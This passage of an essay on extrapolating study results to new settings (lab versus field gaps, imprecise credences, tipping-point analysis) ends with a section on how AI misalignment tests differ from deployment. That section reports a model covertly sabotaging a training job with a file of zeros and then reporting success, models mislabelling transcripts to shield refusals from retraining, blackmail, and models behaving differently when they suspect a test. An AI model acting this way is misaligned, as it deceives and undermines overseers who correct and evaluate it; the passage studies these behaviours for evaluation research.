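| Gender differences | 22 | .28 | .13 |
| Aggression | 17 | .63 | .13 |
| Leadership | 18 | .69 | .21 |

The standard deviation is the column to use for estimating the spread of the bias. Research on gender differences has by far the lowest correlation, but its gaps are smaller than average. Its effects are so small that laboratory results can put them in the wrong order while staying close to each one's real-world size. A gap of .13 is still enough to reverse the sign of a small effect, which is a concern for readers who only care about direction.

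With 18 pairs, chance alone moves an estimated standard deviation by about 17% either way, compared with 5% for 216 pairs. That can't easily explain the difference between .09 and .21, but these two topics are the most extreme in Mitchell's list, and extreme results tend to be partly due to chance. A single unusual case can also change the results a lot. Mitchell left out one comparison in which the laboratory and the field disagreed wildly, and including it would have cut the correlation for all of social psychology from .53 to .29.

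A compromise is to start with the narrow class and pull its variance towards the broad one. Treat the broad class as if it contributed, say, ten extra cases. For organizational behaviour, whose 18 pairs count as 17 because the mean uses up one, that gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{17 \times 0.09^2 + 10 \times 0.18^2}{27}} = 0.13$$

and for leadership it gives 0.20. The ten is a judgement. It should be higher when the narrow class looks arbitrary, and lower when there is a good reason to think that its gaps really are different.

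If a researcher narrows the class using whichever feature best explains the past gaps, that feature deserves little trust until it predicts a case the researcher set aside. With as few as five studies and many candidate variables, one variable will usually fit well by accident. Vivalt's slides include a test in which she picked the single best explanatory variable for each combination of programme and outcome. For deworming and weight-for-height, with five studies, the best variable cut the unexplained variance from 0.0189 to 0.0053. For conditional cash transfers and school enrolment, with 36 studies, the best variable cut it only from 0.0010 to 0.0008.

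Vivalt resists giving one number for how well results generalize. In a reply to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, she points out that the amount of unexplained variation depends on the model, and that she would welcome a model that explained more of it. There is some evidence that a model can do this. *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?* (List, 2020) describes a study in which Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer tried to predict the effect of a training programme in one location from its effects in four very different ones, with some success after they adjusted for the differences.

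Coppock and Green (2015) note that laboratory and field studies typically differ under all four headings of external validity at once. By Slough and Tyson's argument, the gap between their results therefore can't isolate the effect of the setting. A reader who needs only the total correction can still use that gap if the new study differs from its target in roughly the same mix of ways.

### Treating the shift as random

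Some statisticians account for the spread by assuming that the shift between a study and its target is a random draw. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, do this with groups of studies that estimate similar effects. They treat the studies in a group as exchangeable and write ν for the variance of the true effects around the group's average. They set aside one study in each group, predict its estimate from the others, and count how often the prediction interval contains the actual estimate.

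If two studies each have a standard error of 1 point and their true effects are equal, their estimates should differ with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. A 90% interval for the second estimate therefore extends 2.33 points either side of the first. But if the true effects vary with variance ν = 2, each adds 2 to the variance of the difference, and its standard deviation becomes √(1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 2.45. The 2.33-point interval then contains the second estimate only 66% of the time. An analyst who sees 66% across many groups can raise ν until the intervals contain the second estimate 90% of the time. The bias spread for applying one study to one new setting is then √(2ν), which is 2 points here. Averaging many studies would reduce it towards √ν, or 1.41 points, but no further.

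Schorfheide and You applied this to psychology experiments that many laboratories had repeated, to randomized trials of microcredit, and to the nudges that DellaVigna and Linos collected. In all three, intervals based only on the reported standard errors contained the held-out estimate too rarely. For many groups, the true effects varied by substantially more than the standard errors. Schorfheide and You advise readers to scale up the standard errors mentally before generalizing from a study. They also note that publication bias can cause the same mismatch, so some of the variation the method attributes to differences between settings may come from selective publication.

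In *Calibrated inference* (2022), Jeong and Rothenhäusler try to estimate the shift from a single data set. In their model, the study samples from a distorted version of the target population, where random errors have made some kinds of people or events a little too common and others too rare. They prove that, if these distortions are symmetric, the variance of every average grows by the same factor, δ². An analyst who can find δ for one quantity can therefore use it for the others.

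To find δ, the analyst compares several analyses that ought to agree. Suppose five reasonable ways to adjust an estimate of a training course's effect on wages would all give the same answer in the target population. Sampling error should make them differ by about 1 point, but they typically differ by 2. Then δ, the ratio of the actual difference to the expected one, is about 2, and an interval of 3 points either way should widen to 6.

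The symmetry assumption has serious drawbacks. It makes the average shift zero, which would have been wrong for academic nudges and for stated willingness to pay. It also implies that a distortion big enough to matter should make the analyses disagree, which hypothetical bias wouldn't do. Five careful analyses of a survey about imaginary purchases could agree perfectly, because they would all use answers from people who didn't have to pay. Jeong and Rothenhäusler present their model as one of small errors in data collection, and mostly study shifts about as large as sampling error. They think the method is also useful for shifts that stay the same size as the sample grows, but they leave the proof to later work.

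In a post about a revised version of her paper on development programmes, Vivalt reports a correlation of 0.54 between how much effects vary within studies and how much they vary between studies, using averages for each combination of programme and outcome. The relationship was much noisier for single studies, so the variation within one study is a weak guide to how well its result will apply elsewhere.

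The intervals in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) treat the shift as random and are valid on average over both sampling and the shift. Across many studies with shifts of this kind, 95% intervals would contain the truth 95% of the time, but the interval for one badly distorted study could easily miss it. The usual alternative is to calculate the effect of the worst shift within a limit that the analyst has to choose.

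### One record turned into a bias spread

Suppose a laboratory experiment finds that groups perform better when their leader asks for suggestions, with an effect of *r* = .20 and a standard error of .05. A firm wants to know whether the same would happen in its offices. Mitchell's record gives a bias spread as follows:

1. **Choose the class.** The experiment belongs to both leadership and organizational behaviour, whose adjusted spreads are .20 and .13. Averaging their squares gives a variance of .028, or a spread of .17.
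2. **Remove sampling error.** Mitchell's gaps include chance errors in both the laboratory and the field averages. If each average has a standard error of .05, chance accounts for .005 of the variance. That leaves .023, or a spread of .15.
3. **Allow for a single experiment.** The record compares averages of many studies, and one experiment can differ from the average for its topic. If such differences have a spread of .10, the variance rises to .033 and the spread to .18.
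4. **Allow for a case outside the class.** Give a 10% chance that this firm is unlike anything in the record, with a spread of .40. The variance becomes 0.9 × .033 + 0.1 × .40² = .046, a spread of .21.

Subtracting the record's mean gap of .01 lowers the best estimate to .19. Combining the experiment's sampling error with the spread of the bias gives a total error of .22. With a flat prior, the chance that the effect is positive in the firm's offices is about 81%. Taken at face value, the result was four standard errors above zero, which made a positive effect look practically certain.

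The calculation implies a 19% chance of a reversal, which can be roughly checked against Mitchell's reversal rates. An effect of .20 is on the border between his small effects, 23% of which reversed, and his medium ones, 6% of which did. The 19% is towards the cautious end of that range, which suits a single experiment with an allowance for surprises.

The standard errors in step 2, the .10 in step 3 and the allowance in step 4 are guesses, so the firm should vary them. It can also vary the choice of class. Using only the raw leadership figure of .21 gives a 78% chance of a positive effect, and using only the organizational behaviour figure of .09 gives 86%.

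## What to do when no probability can be put on the bias

The firm could vary its guesses without changing its answer much, because Mitchell's record limited how wrong the laboratory was likely to be. The food inspector has no such record until somebody makes the unannounced visits. She still starts with a 25% chance that the kitchen is unsafe and a 60% chance that an announced visit is uninformative.

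But suppose she can't say how the other 40% divides between the intended reading, in which a clean report points to a safe kitchen, and the reversed one, in which it points to people scrubbing because they have something to hide. With the same probabilities of a clean report as before, her belief depends on that split:

| Intended reading | Reversed reading | Belief after a clean report | Belief after a dirty report |
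|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 18% | 38% |
| 30% | 10% | 21% | 31% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| 0% | 40% | 33% | 15% |

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what she should do next. Some say she should pick a split, some say she should keep the whole range, and others say she should draw no conclusion until she knows how an announced visit relates to an ordinary night.

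### Picking a distribution anyway

The argument for picking a split is that she will act as if she had one anyway. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs by bets, and said that anyone who walks to a railway station is betting that the train will run. Suppose closing the kitchen costs $30,000 in lost trade, and leaving an unsafe kitchen open costs $100,000 in illness. Leaving it open is cheaper on average only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 30%. If she leaves it open, she has treated the chance as below 30%, so she may as well choose a number deliberately and let others criticise it. Turner and colleagues' assessors did this when they marked ranges for biases that nobody had measured.

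The main objection is that people without relevant knowledge tend to treat both directions alike, and what counts as alike depends on how they describe the problem. Suppose the pump engineer knows only that the bench failure rate is between a tenth of the hospital rate and ten times the hospital rate. If she spreads her belief evenly over orders of magnitude, there is a 50% chance that the bench rate is too high. If she spreads it evenly over the bench rate as a multiple of the hospital rate, from 0.1 to 10, the chance is (10 − 1) / (10 − 0.1) = 91%, even though she knows nothing more than before.

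The inspector's estimate also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she gives the intended and reversed readings equal weight, she stays at 25%. But she might think of two ways for a visit to work as intended (the staff don't bother to prepare, or they prepare but can't hide the damage) and one way for it to reverse. Giving those three equal weight takes her to 23%. A colleague who thought of one way for it to work and two for it to reverse would end at 28%.

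Defenders reply that the choice should be based on what is known about the subject. The engineer has a reason to use orders of magnitude, since failure rates differ by factors, and the inspector knows a fair amount about restaurants. Any remaining arbitrariness may not affect the decision. Both inspectors leave the kitchen open, because 23% and 28% are both below the 30% threshold.

That is a good reply, but the betting argument doesn't show that she has a particular number in mind. Leaving the kitchen open shows only that she treats the chance as below 30%, and she would also leave it open if her belief were a range from 18% to 28%.

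### Keeping a range

An *imprecise credence* represents a belief as a set of probabilities. The inspector keeps every split in the table, applies Bayes' rule to each, and says that the chance of an unsafe kitchen is now between 18% and 33%. She doesn't have to invent a reason for preferring one split.

A dirty report would also spread her belief out, to between 15% and 38%. So whichever report she gets, a belief that was exactly 25% becomes less precise. Statisticians call this *dilation*, and *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) works out conditions under which it occurs. It occurs only when the relation between the evidence and the claim is unknown. If the inspector knew that the report was unrelated to the state of the kitchen, she would stay at 25%, and if she knew exactly how the two were related, she would move to a single new number.

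More reports of the same kind can widen the spread. Suppose each uninformative visit independently has a 60% chance of a clean report. After ten clean reports, her belief ranges from under 1%, if the informative visits all work as intended, to 93%, if they all reverse. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain models dilation also occurs as the data grow without limit. She needs evidence about which reading is correct, and announced visits don't supply it while the split stays completely open.

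Dilation can also make free information look harmful. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with a familiar result, due to Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose the inspector always plans for the worst probability in her range:

1. Before the visit, leaving the kitchen open has an expected cost of $25,000 and closing it costs $30,000, so she leaves it open.
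2. After a clean report, the worst probability is 33%. Leaving it open now has an expected cost of $33,000, so she closes it.
3. After a dirty report, the worst probability is 38%, so she closes it.

She can predict that the visit will make her close the kitchen, which she currently thinks is the worse choice, so she would pay up to $5,000 not to see the report.

The usual reply is that the decision rule is at fault. If she compares whole plans before the visit, the plan to leave the kitchen open whatever the report has an expected cost of $25,000 on every split, and she can carry it out by ignoring the report. But she then has to stick to the plan even when, after the report, her own rule requires her to close the kitchen. A more permissive rule would allow any action that is best on at least one split. She could then leave the kitchen open without breaking the rule, but the rule wouldn't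 determine whether she should.

Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation discredits imprecise credences altogether. In his example, a friend knows whether some claim is true, and you have no idea. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, with the correct answer on the heads side. The coin lands with "true" showing. It therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads must now match your credence in the claim.

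If you gave heads 50% and your probability for the claim ranged from 0% to 100%, one of them has to change. Either the claim's probability is now 50%, though the toss gave you no evidence about it, or you no longer have any idea whether a fair coin landed heads. White finds both absurd and concludes that you should have given the claim 50% from the start. He also points out that you could have predicted that your probability for heads would spread to 0–100% whichever side landed up, which seems a reason to have adopted that range before the toss.

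James Joyce accepts that seeing the word on the coin's upper side spreads your probability for heads from 50% to a range of 0% to 100%. You gave heads 50% because you knew the coin's chance of landing heads and nothing else about this toss. The word is further evidence about how the coin landed, and how strongly it supports heads or tails depends on how likely the claim was, which you don't know. Joyce also denies that the range fully describes your belief. The range is the same whether you see "true" or "false", but any probability for the claim that makes heads likely after "true" makes heads unlikely after "false".

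The inspector's table has the same pattern. The split that gives 18% after a clean report gives 38% after a dirty one, and puts the chance of a clean report at 66%. Her average belief after the report is therefore 0.66 × 18 + 0.34 × 38 = 25%, where she began. The same is true of every split in her set, so the predictable spread isn't a sign of incoherence. But Joyce's reply doesn't help her decide about the kitchen.

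Hilary Greaves's "Cluelessness" (2016) helps to show when a range is worth using. Helping someone across the road may change who meets whom for centuries, but we have no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, and any story about harm has an equally plausible counterpart about benefit. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat the two directions alike here. Giving to a malaria charity is harder to judge, because saving lives may change the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this does good and that it does harm, and no agreed way to weigh them. Equal weights look arbitrary in this case, and Greaves explores imprecise credences as a way to represent such cases.

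Most doubts about study settings combine a lack of reasons to favour either direction with conflicting reasons for both. The colour of the laboratory walls might affect a pump test, but nobody has a reason to favour either direction, so a spread centred on zero is fine. The inspector has a better case for a range, because she has real reasons on both sides: careless kitchens get caught, and guilty ones clean up.

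She also has to justify the ends of the range. The range reaches 33% only if she takes seriously the possibility that no announced visit works as intended. If she is sure that the intended reading should get at least 25 of the 40 percentage points, the range shrinks to between 18% and 23%, and a clean report clearly counts in the kitchen's favour. But choosing that minimum of 25 may be as hard as choosing a single split.

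### Waiting for a mechanism

Others think the inspector shouldn't draw any conclusion until she knows how the announced visit and the ordinary night are connected. The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks (1995) take this position on animal experiments in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*. They call the inference from animals to people "doubly probabilistic" because only some of the animals react and only some people would, and it is also uncertain whether the animal result is relevant to people at all. They argue that the inference is sound only if there are no causally relevant differences between the animals and people.

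That condition is hard to meet, because species often achieve the same result through different processes. Rats and people both get rid of phenol, a poisonous chemical. People attach sulphate to about 80% of it and glucuronic acid to 12%, while rats attach sulphate to 45% and glucuronic acid to 40%. A researcher who saw only that both species get rid of phenol might wrongly assume that they use the same process.

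To find out whether the mechanisms in animals and people match, researchers have to study them in people. LaFollette and Shanks argue that by the time researchers know enough about people to rely on an animal study, they probably know most of what they wanted to learn from it. Philosophers now call this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

Past records can help here, because they show how often animal results have held in people, even if the reader doesn't know why. LaFollette and Shanks discuss a claim that all of the roughly 30 agents known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. But in one set of tests, 19 of 20 substances that were probably harmless to people also gave rats cancer. A positive rat test then has a likelihood ratio of about 1 / 0.95 = 1.05, which makes it practically worthless. A negative test may be no better. If rat tests detect only 95% of human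 carcinogens, they would still detect all 30 about a fifth of the time, and a negative result would have a ratio of 0.05 / 0.05 = 1.

They also object that many of the 30 agents might belong to one chemical family, in which case the record wouldn't support predictions about other chemicals. These are good criticisms of this record, but a large and varied record with few false alarms would deserve some trust even if nobody had identified a mechanism.

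Daniel Steel proposed another approach, called *comparative process tracing*. *Models and mechanisms* presents it as an answer to two demands on any account of animal research, which must justify inferences from animals to people despite relevant differences between them, and must do so with limited information about people. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes Steel's main example, aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too.

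If everything the toxin does to the liver passes through the last step in a chain, researchers can check whether exposure changes that step in people as it does in animals. If it does, any differences between the species at earlier steps didn't block the effect, so researchers don't need to study those steps in people.

Khosrowi thinks this works best for explaining something that has already happened, because researchers can then examine the people who were exposed. But policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried in the target population. Free bed nets, for example, reduce malaria only if people hang them properly, and in some places people use them for fishing. In a district that has never had bed nets, there are no data on how people would use them. Researchers could hand out nets to find out, but that trial would measure the effect on malaria directly,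 so they would no longer need the original study to predict it.

He suggests checking parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a free net. Residents may answer wrongly, or say what they think will get them a net. But these checks can rule out some ways the programme could fail, and they avoid the circle because they don't by themselves measure its effect on malaria.

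Khosrowi also gives a reason to distrust statistical adjustment when nobody has checked the mechanism. In his example, extra tutoring makes schooling more effective in one population but less so in another, where other pupils stigmatize those who need it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of class raises test scores by 2 points, and each hour of tutoring adds 1 point to that effect. Pupils in the study get 3 hours of tutoring, so the effect is 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 points. Pupils in the target population get 2 hours, so the adjusted prediction is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 points. If stigma means that each hour of tutoring there subtracts 1.5 points, the true effect is 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1 point, so the prediction has the wrong sign even though the analyst adjusted for the right variable.

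Nancy Cartwright asks for the same sort of local evidence. In her view, a cause produces its effect only with the help of other conditions, and a trial in one place doesn't show that those conditions exist elsewhere. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented trial. A court in Riverside County, California, mails reminders about jury duty, and a postcard that threatens fines raises turnout by 10% compared with an ordinary one. The same trial in neighboring Orange County, which is richer, finds no effect. The first trial was properly randomized, but "enforcement messages cause juror turnout" was too broad a conclusion to draw from it.

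Collins recounts in *Validity* how the economist John List had professional sports-card dealers play laboratory games in which they could reward a stranger's trust. The dealers appeared altruistic. List then sent buyers to their stalls to ask for cards of a given quality, and the dealers didn't supply better cards to buyers who offered more. The participants were the same in both settings, so a table of population differences would have been empty.

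People who demand local evidence can end up refusing to learn anything from a study. Cartwright herself warns against this in a 2018 article with the economist Angus Deaton, which Collins quotes. They complain that people treat external validity as something a trial either has or lacks. They say that external validity in this sense is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trials to be useful", and that demanding it distracts from other, more complex uses of a trial's results. Esterling and colleagues also apply a stricter standard than the inspector needs. They ask which assumptions would make a causal claim follow *deductively*, but a result can make a claim more probable without guaranteeing it.

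LaFollette and Shanks give a graded version of their view in *Causal Disanalogy I* (1996), in which the less we know about the extent and importance of the differences, the less confident we should be that the result is relevant. Following this advice is much like lowering a trust weight, so the reader must again choose a number or a range. Philosophers also disagree about how much local evidence a study needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) contrasts Lorenzo Sartori, who wants inferences from animals justified case by case, with Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie, who allow background knowledge such as shared ancestry to support them. AI systems share no ancestry with living things, and Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, sees many of the difficulties in research on language models as questions about the limits of extrapolation.

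### Finding the tipping point

A *tipping-point analysis* finds how large, or how probable, the reversing bias would have to be to cancel the conclusion. People can use it even if they disagree about the bias. For the inspector, the tipping point is the middle row of the table, where the reversed reading is as likely as the intended one. She can judge which reading is more likely without putting a probability on either.

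When a study estimates a quantity, the tipping point is the size of bias at which the conclusion would change. The poll at 52% had a tipping point of +2 points, which is less than its bias spread of 2.6 points. A poll at 57% would have a tipping point of +7 points, about 2.7 times that spread, so an unknown bias is a much weaker objection to it.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning about smoking in 1959. Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and some critics suggested that a hidden trait caused both the smoking and the cancer. Cornfield and colleagues showed that such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the whole difference. They could tell critics what to look for without putting a probability on the trait's existence.

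The analysis takes four steps:

1. Say what would change your mind, such as an effect of zero or a probability at which you would act differently.
2. Calculate the bias, or the weight on the reversed reading, that would bring the result to that point.
3. Describe what would have to be true in the world for the bias to be that large.
4. Compare that description with past records, known mechanisms and the opinion of someone who disliked the result.

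Step 1 matters because the tipping point for a decision can be very different from the tipping point for the direction of the update. If closing costs $30,000, the inspector changes her decision only when her belief reaches 30%. To reach 30%, she has to give the reversed reading 32.5 of the 40 percentage points, over four times as much as the intended reading. She may have no idea which reading is more likely but still be sure that the reversed one isn't four times as likely as the other.

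Someone who has picked a distribution can calculate how much of it lies beyond the tipping point, and someone with a range can check whether it includes the tipping point. Someone waiting for a mechanism can use step 3 to see what to investigate. The inspector, for example, might ask former kitchen staff whether the dirtiest places cleaned hardest before a visit.

A tipping point depends on what the analyst holds fixed. The inspector assumed that uninformative visits are equally likely to pass safe and unsafe kitchens. If they instead pass 70% of unsafe kitchens and 50% of safe ones, the intended reading has to be three times as likely as the reversed one before a clean report is reassuring. Biases can also combine. An effect of 4 points would survive either of two biases of +2.5 points alone, but the two together would more than cancel it.

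### When the choice of answer changes the decision

The table shows what the inspector would do after a clean report at different costs of closing, with the cost of an unsafe kitchen held at $100,000. The single split is 30% intended and 10% reversed. Someone who draws no inference from the report acts on the original 25%.

| Cost of closing | Single split (21%) | Range (18% to 33%) | No inference yet (25%) |
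|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Close | Close | Close |
| $23,000 | Leave open | Unsettled | Close |
| $30,000 | Leave open | Unsettled | Leave open |
| $40,000 | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open |

When closing is very cheap or very expensive, the philosophical disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If closing costs $23,000, picking a split and withholding the inference lead to opposite actions, because a small update crosses the threshold for closing. At $30,000 both lead to the same action, but the range still includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold. An inspector who plans for the worst would close in both cases.

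The answers also differ on whether to pay for more evidence. Suppose closing costs $30,000, and for $3,000 the inspector can find out for certain which reading applies to this restaurant. If the reversed reading applies, a clean report puts the chance of an unsafe kitchen at 50%, and closing saves $20,000 on average. With the single split, the reversed reading has only a 7% chance of applying after a clean report, so the information is worth about $1,400 and she shouldn't buy it. Across the whole range of splits, the information is worth anything from nothing to $5,200, so the range doesn't settle whether she should buy it. An inspector who won't use the report without knowing how it relates to an ordinary night must either buy the information or decide without the report.

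## How misalignment experiments differ from real use, and which way each difference points

AI developers who test a model before release are in much the same position as the inspector. They watch what the model does in a staged situation, but they want to know how it would behave in ordinary use with real users. They may be testing a claim about possibility, that the model sometimes deceives the people it works for while doing a realistic job, or a claim about frequency, that it does so in more than one job in 100,000. One clear case can almost settle the claim about possibility while leaving the frequency very uncertain. A difference between test and deployment can therefore invalidate an estimate of frequency without much effect on the evidence that deception is possible.

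### Scenarios built to provoke a failure

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate search for serious misbehaviour by AI agents in simulated jobs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the report. Petri, a language model acting as an auditor, plays the human colleagues and simulates the surroundings.

In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team is about to run training that suppresses a model's internal representations of introspection. According to the message history, Gemini has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights. In the report's featured transcript, Gemini planted a file of zeros where the training job would look for its target vectors. The job ran normally and suppressed nothing.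 Gemini reported success and admitted the swap only when the lead asked direct questions.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had another model classify the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorization in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. The other ten models never intervened covertly in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes blocked or changed the job and told the team. With only 20 runs per model, Gemini's rate of covert sabotage in this scenario could be anywhere from about 34% to 74% because of chance alone, and a model with no covert cases could still have a rate of up to 16%.

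They say that how much such a case should change anyone's view of deployment risk depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves the same way outside the audit. They also ask why the model acted as it did, because a model that fails to recognize a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and acts anyway.

How often misbehavior occurs in real use depends heavily on how plausible the study's setup is. Suppose an agent meets a situation like this one, with a decision it objects to and an easy way to undo it unseen, once in 100,000 jobs. A 55% rate of covert sabotage in that situation adds about one case per 180,000 jobs. Reading the 55% as a general rate would overstate this contribution by a factor of 100,000. The total rate could still be higher than one in 180,000, because the agent might also sabotage other kinds of work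 that nobody has simulated.

Another experiment in the report shows how much of a failure can depend on one provoking sentence. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the standard prompt warned that developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the warning was about the label "compliant" instead, the rate fell to 3.3%.

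For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%, and 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. If real labelling jobs seldom mention a consequence, the standard prompt overstates the problem about threefold for this model, though some of the problem remains.

Artificial settings can also hide failures. Opus 4.8 at first seemed to mislabel only 50.0% of the transcripts, because a length limit cut off some of its answers before they reached a label. When the limit was raised, the measured rate rose to 74.4%.

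### Searching for striking cases

A search across many scenarios can mislead through luck. Suppose a model commits sabotage 5% of the time in each of 50 scenarios, and researchers run each scenario 20 times. There is about a 55% chance that at least one scenario shows four or more cases, an apparent rate of at least 20%. Such luck can't explain 11 cases in 20, and researchers can guard against it by repeating a fixed scenario.

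Repeating the scenario doesn't make it representative, though. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mostly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version that would provoke it. The results therefore probably overstate how much worse Gemini is than the rest. A reader comparing two models needs to allow for a wide range of possible bias, even if both took the same test.

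In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test, and that AI researchers risk doing the same.

The featured Gemini transcript is an anecdote in this sense, and mainly shows that the behaviour is possible. The labelling experiment is less vulnerable to this criticism because it holds the transcripts fixed, changes the stated consequence, and measures a large difference in the direction we would expect if the models were motivated to protect refusals. It is still hard to attribute the difference to that motive, because much of the evidence for the motive comes from the models' written reasoning. Lynch and colleagues treat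 that reasoning cautiously, since it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

### When the model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). The standard error of that 8-point difference is about 23 points, so suspicion could have made sabotage much more common, much rarer, or neither. Lynch and colleagues find it striking that Gemini, the only model that repeatedly committed covert sabotage, was also the one that most often suspected a test. They can't rule out that the sabotage and the suspicion both come from the same recognition of the scenario.

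They chose their main cases from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but this is weaker protection than it sounds, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. But GPT-5.2 itself had voiced suspicion of a test in at most 26.8% of runs in either group of alignment tests. So even in the group where it voiced suspicion most often, the copies must have recognised at least 98% of the runs in which it didn't as tests.

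A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently during one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting a test and changing behaviour in response are only weakly linked in open models, though it examines the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

To learn how awareness of being tested affects a model, researchers have to change that awareness. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanies remarks about being tested, then strengthened or weakened it. On a sample of harmful requests, the model QwQ originally showed awareness of a test in 22.9% of its answers. Weakening the pattern lowered the rate to zero, and strengthening it raised the rate to 54.7%. For Qwen3, the three figures were 13.0%, zero and 64.2%.

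In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment, the effect on safety-related behaviour went in opposite directions in different models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes their effects as varying in both magnitude and direction. For a model nobody has examined in this way, their experiment supports allowing for bias in either direction, but not expecting one direction over the other.

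Evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that tests understate misbehavior. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in a scenario from Anthropic's earlier work. If the altered model behaves as the unaltered model would in real use, the original test understated the blackmail rate by about 7 points. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, similarly reports that in Anthropic's own tests, weakening features linked to fake or suspicious content made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more. But the set of features also included one for "rationalism and AI safety", so interventions like these may remove more than the suspicion of a test, and that could account for part of the 7 points.

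*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites two experiments with different results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the written reasoning of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and saw at most small effects on their answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that models which spontaneously mention a test also tend to refuse more and get inflated safety scores. This is a correlation, and an obviously dangerous request could cause both the refusal and the suspicion.

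Awareness of being tested might also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some models misbehave in experiments to play along with the researchers. Telling models that they were talking to real users didn't convince them, and the measured probability of "evaluation" stayed between 15% and 55%. If a model misbehaves only because it has guessed what the experimenter hopes to see, the experiment overstates the risk.

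The same model could show both effects, depending on what it infers the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models comply more when their reasoning treats a prompt as a test of capabilities, and warns against relying on a single overall rate of evaluation awareness.

Making the scenario more realistic may not do much to stop a model from suspecting a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* attributes this awareness to how plausible the task is, not how realistic the scenario is. An agent in a realistic simulated office may still get suspicious if its assignment makes no sense.

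This evidence favours a negative expected bias for Sonnet 4.5, meaning that tests make it look safer than it is, and more tentatively for similar commercial models. For open-weight models, an expected bias near zero with a moderate spread fits the evidence better. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That is reasonable if a formal assessment would imply more confidence than the evaluator had. A reader who still has to form a belief can use the results with a low trust weight, unless the model's awareness of being tested makes those results equally likely from a safe model and a dangerous one.

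### Traits that researchers train in on purpose

Waiting for a dangerous trait to appear on its own is slow and risky, so researchers often study model organisms instead. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) distinguishes the purposes these models serve. The right-hand column adds the questions a result leaves unanswered.

| Type | Example | What a result can support | What it leaves open |
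|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | A model that hides an ability until it sees a password | A safety technique that works here should work on real models | Whether real models are harder after all |
| Natural | A model that becomes broadly misaligned after narrow training on a realistic task | Realistic training can produce this failure | How often developers' own training does |
| Constructed | A model trained directly to scheme | How a model with this trait tends to behave | Whether the trait would arise by itself |

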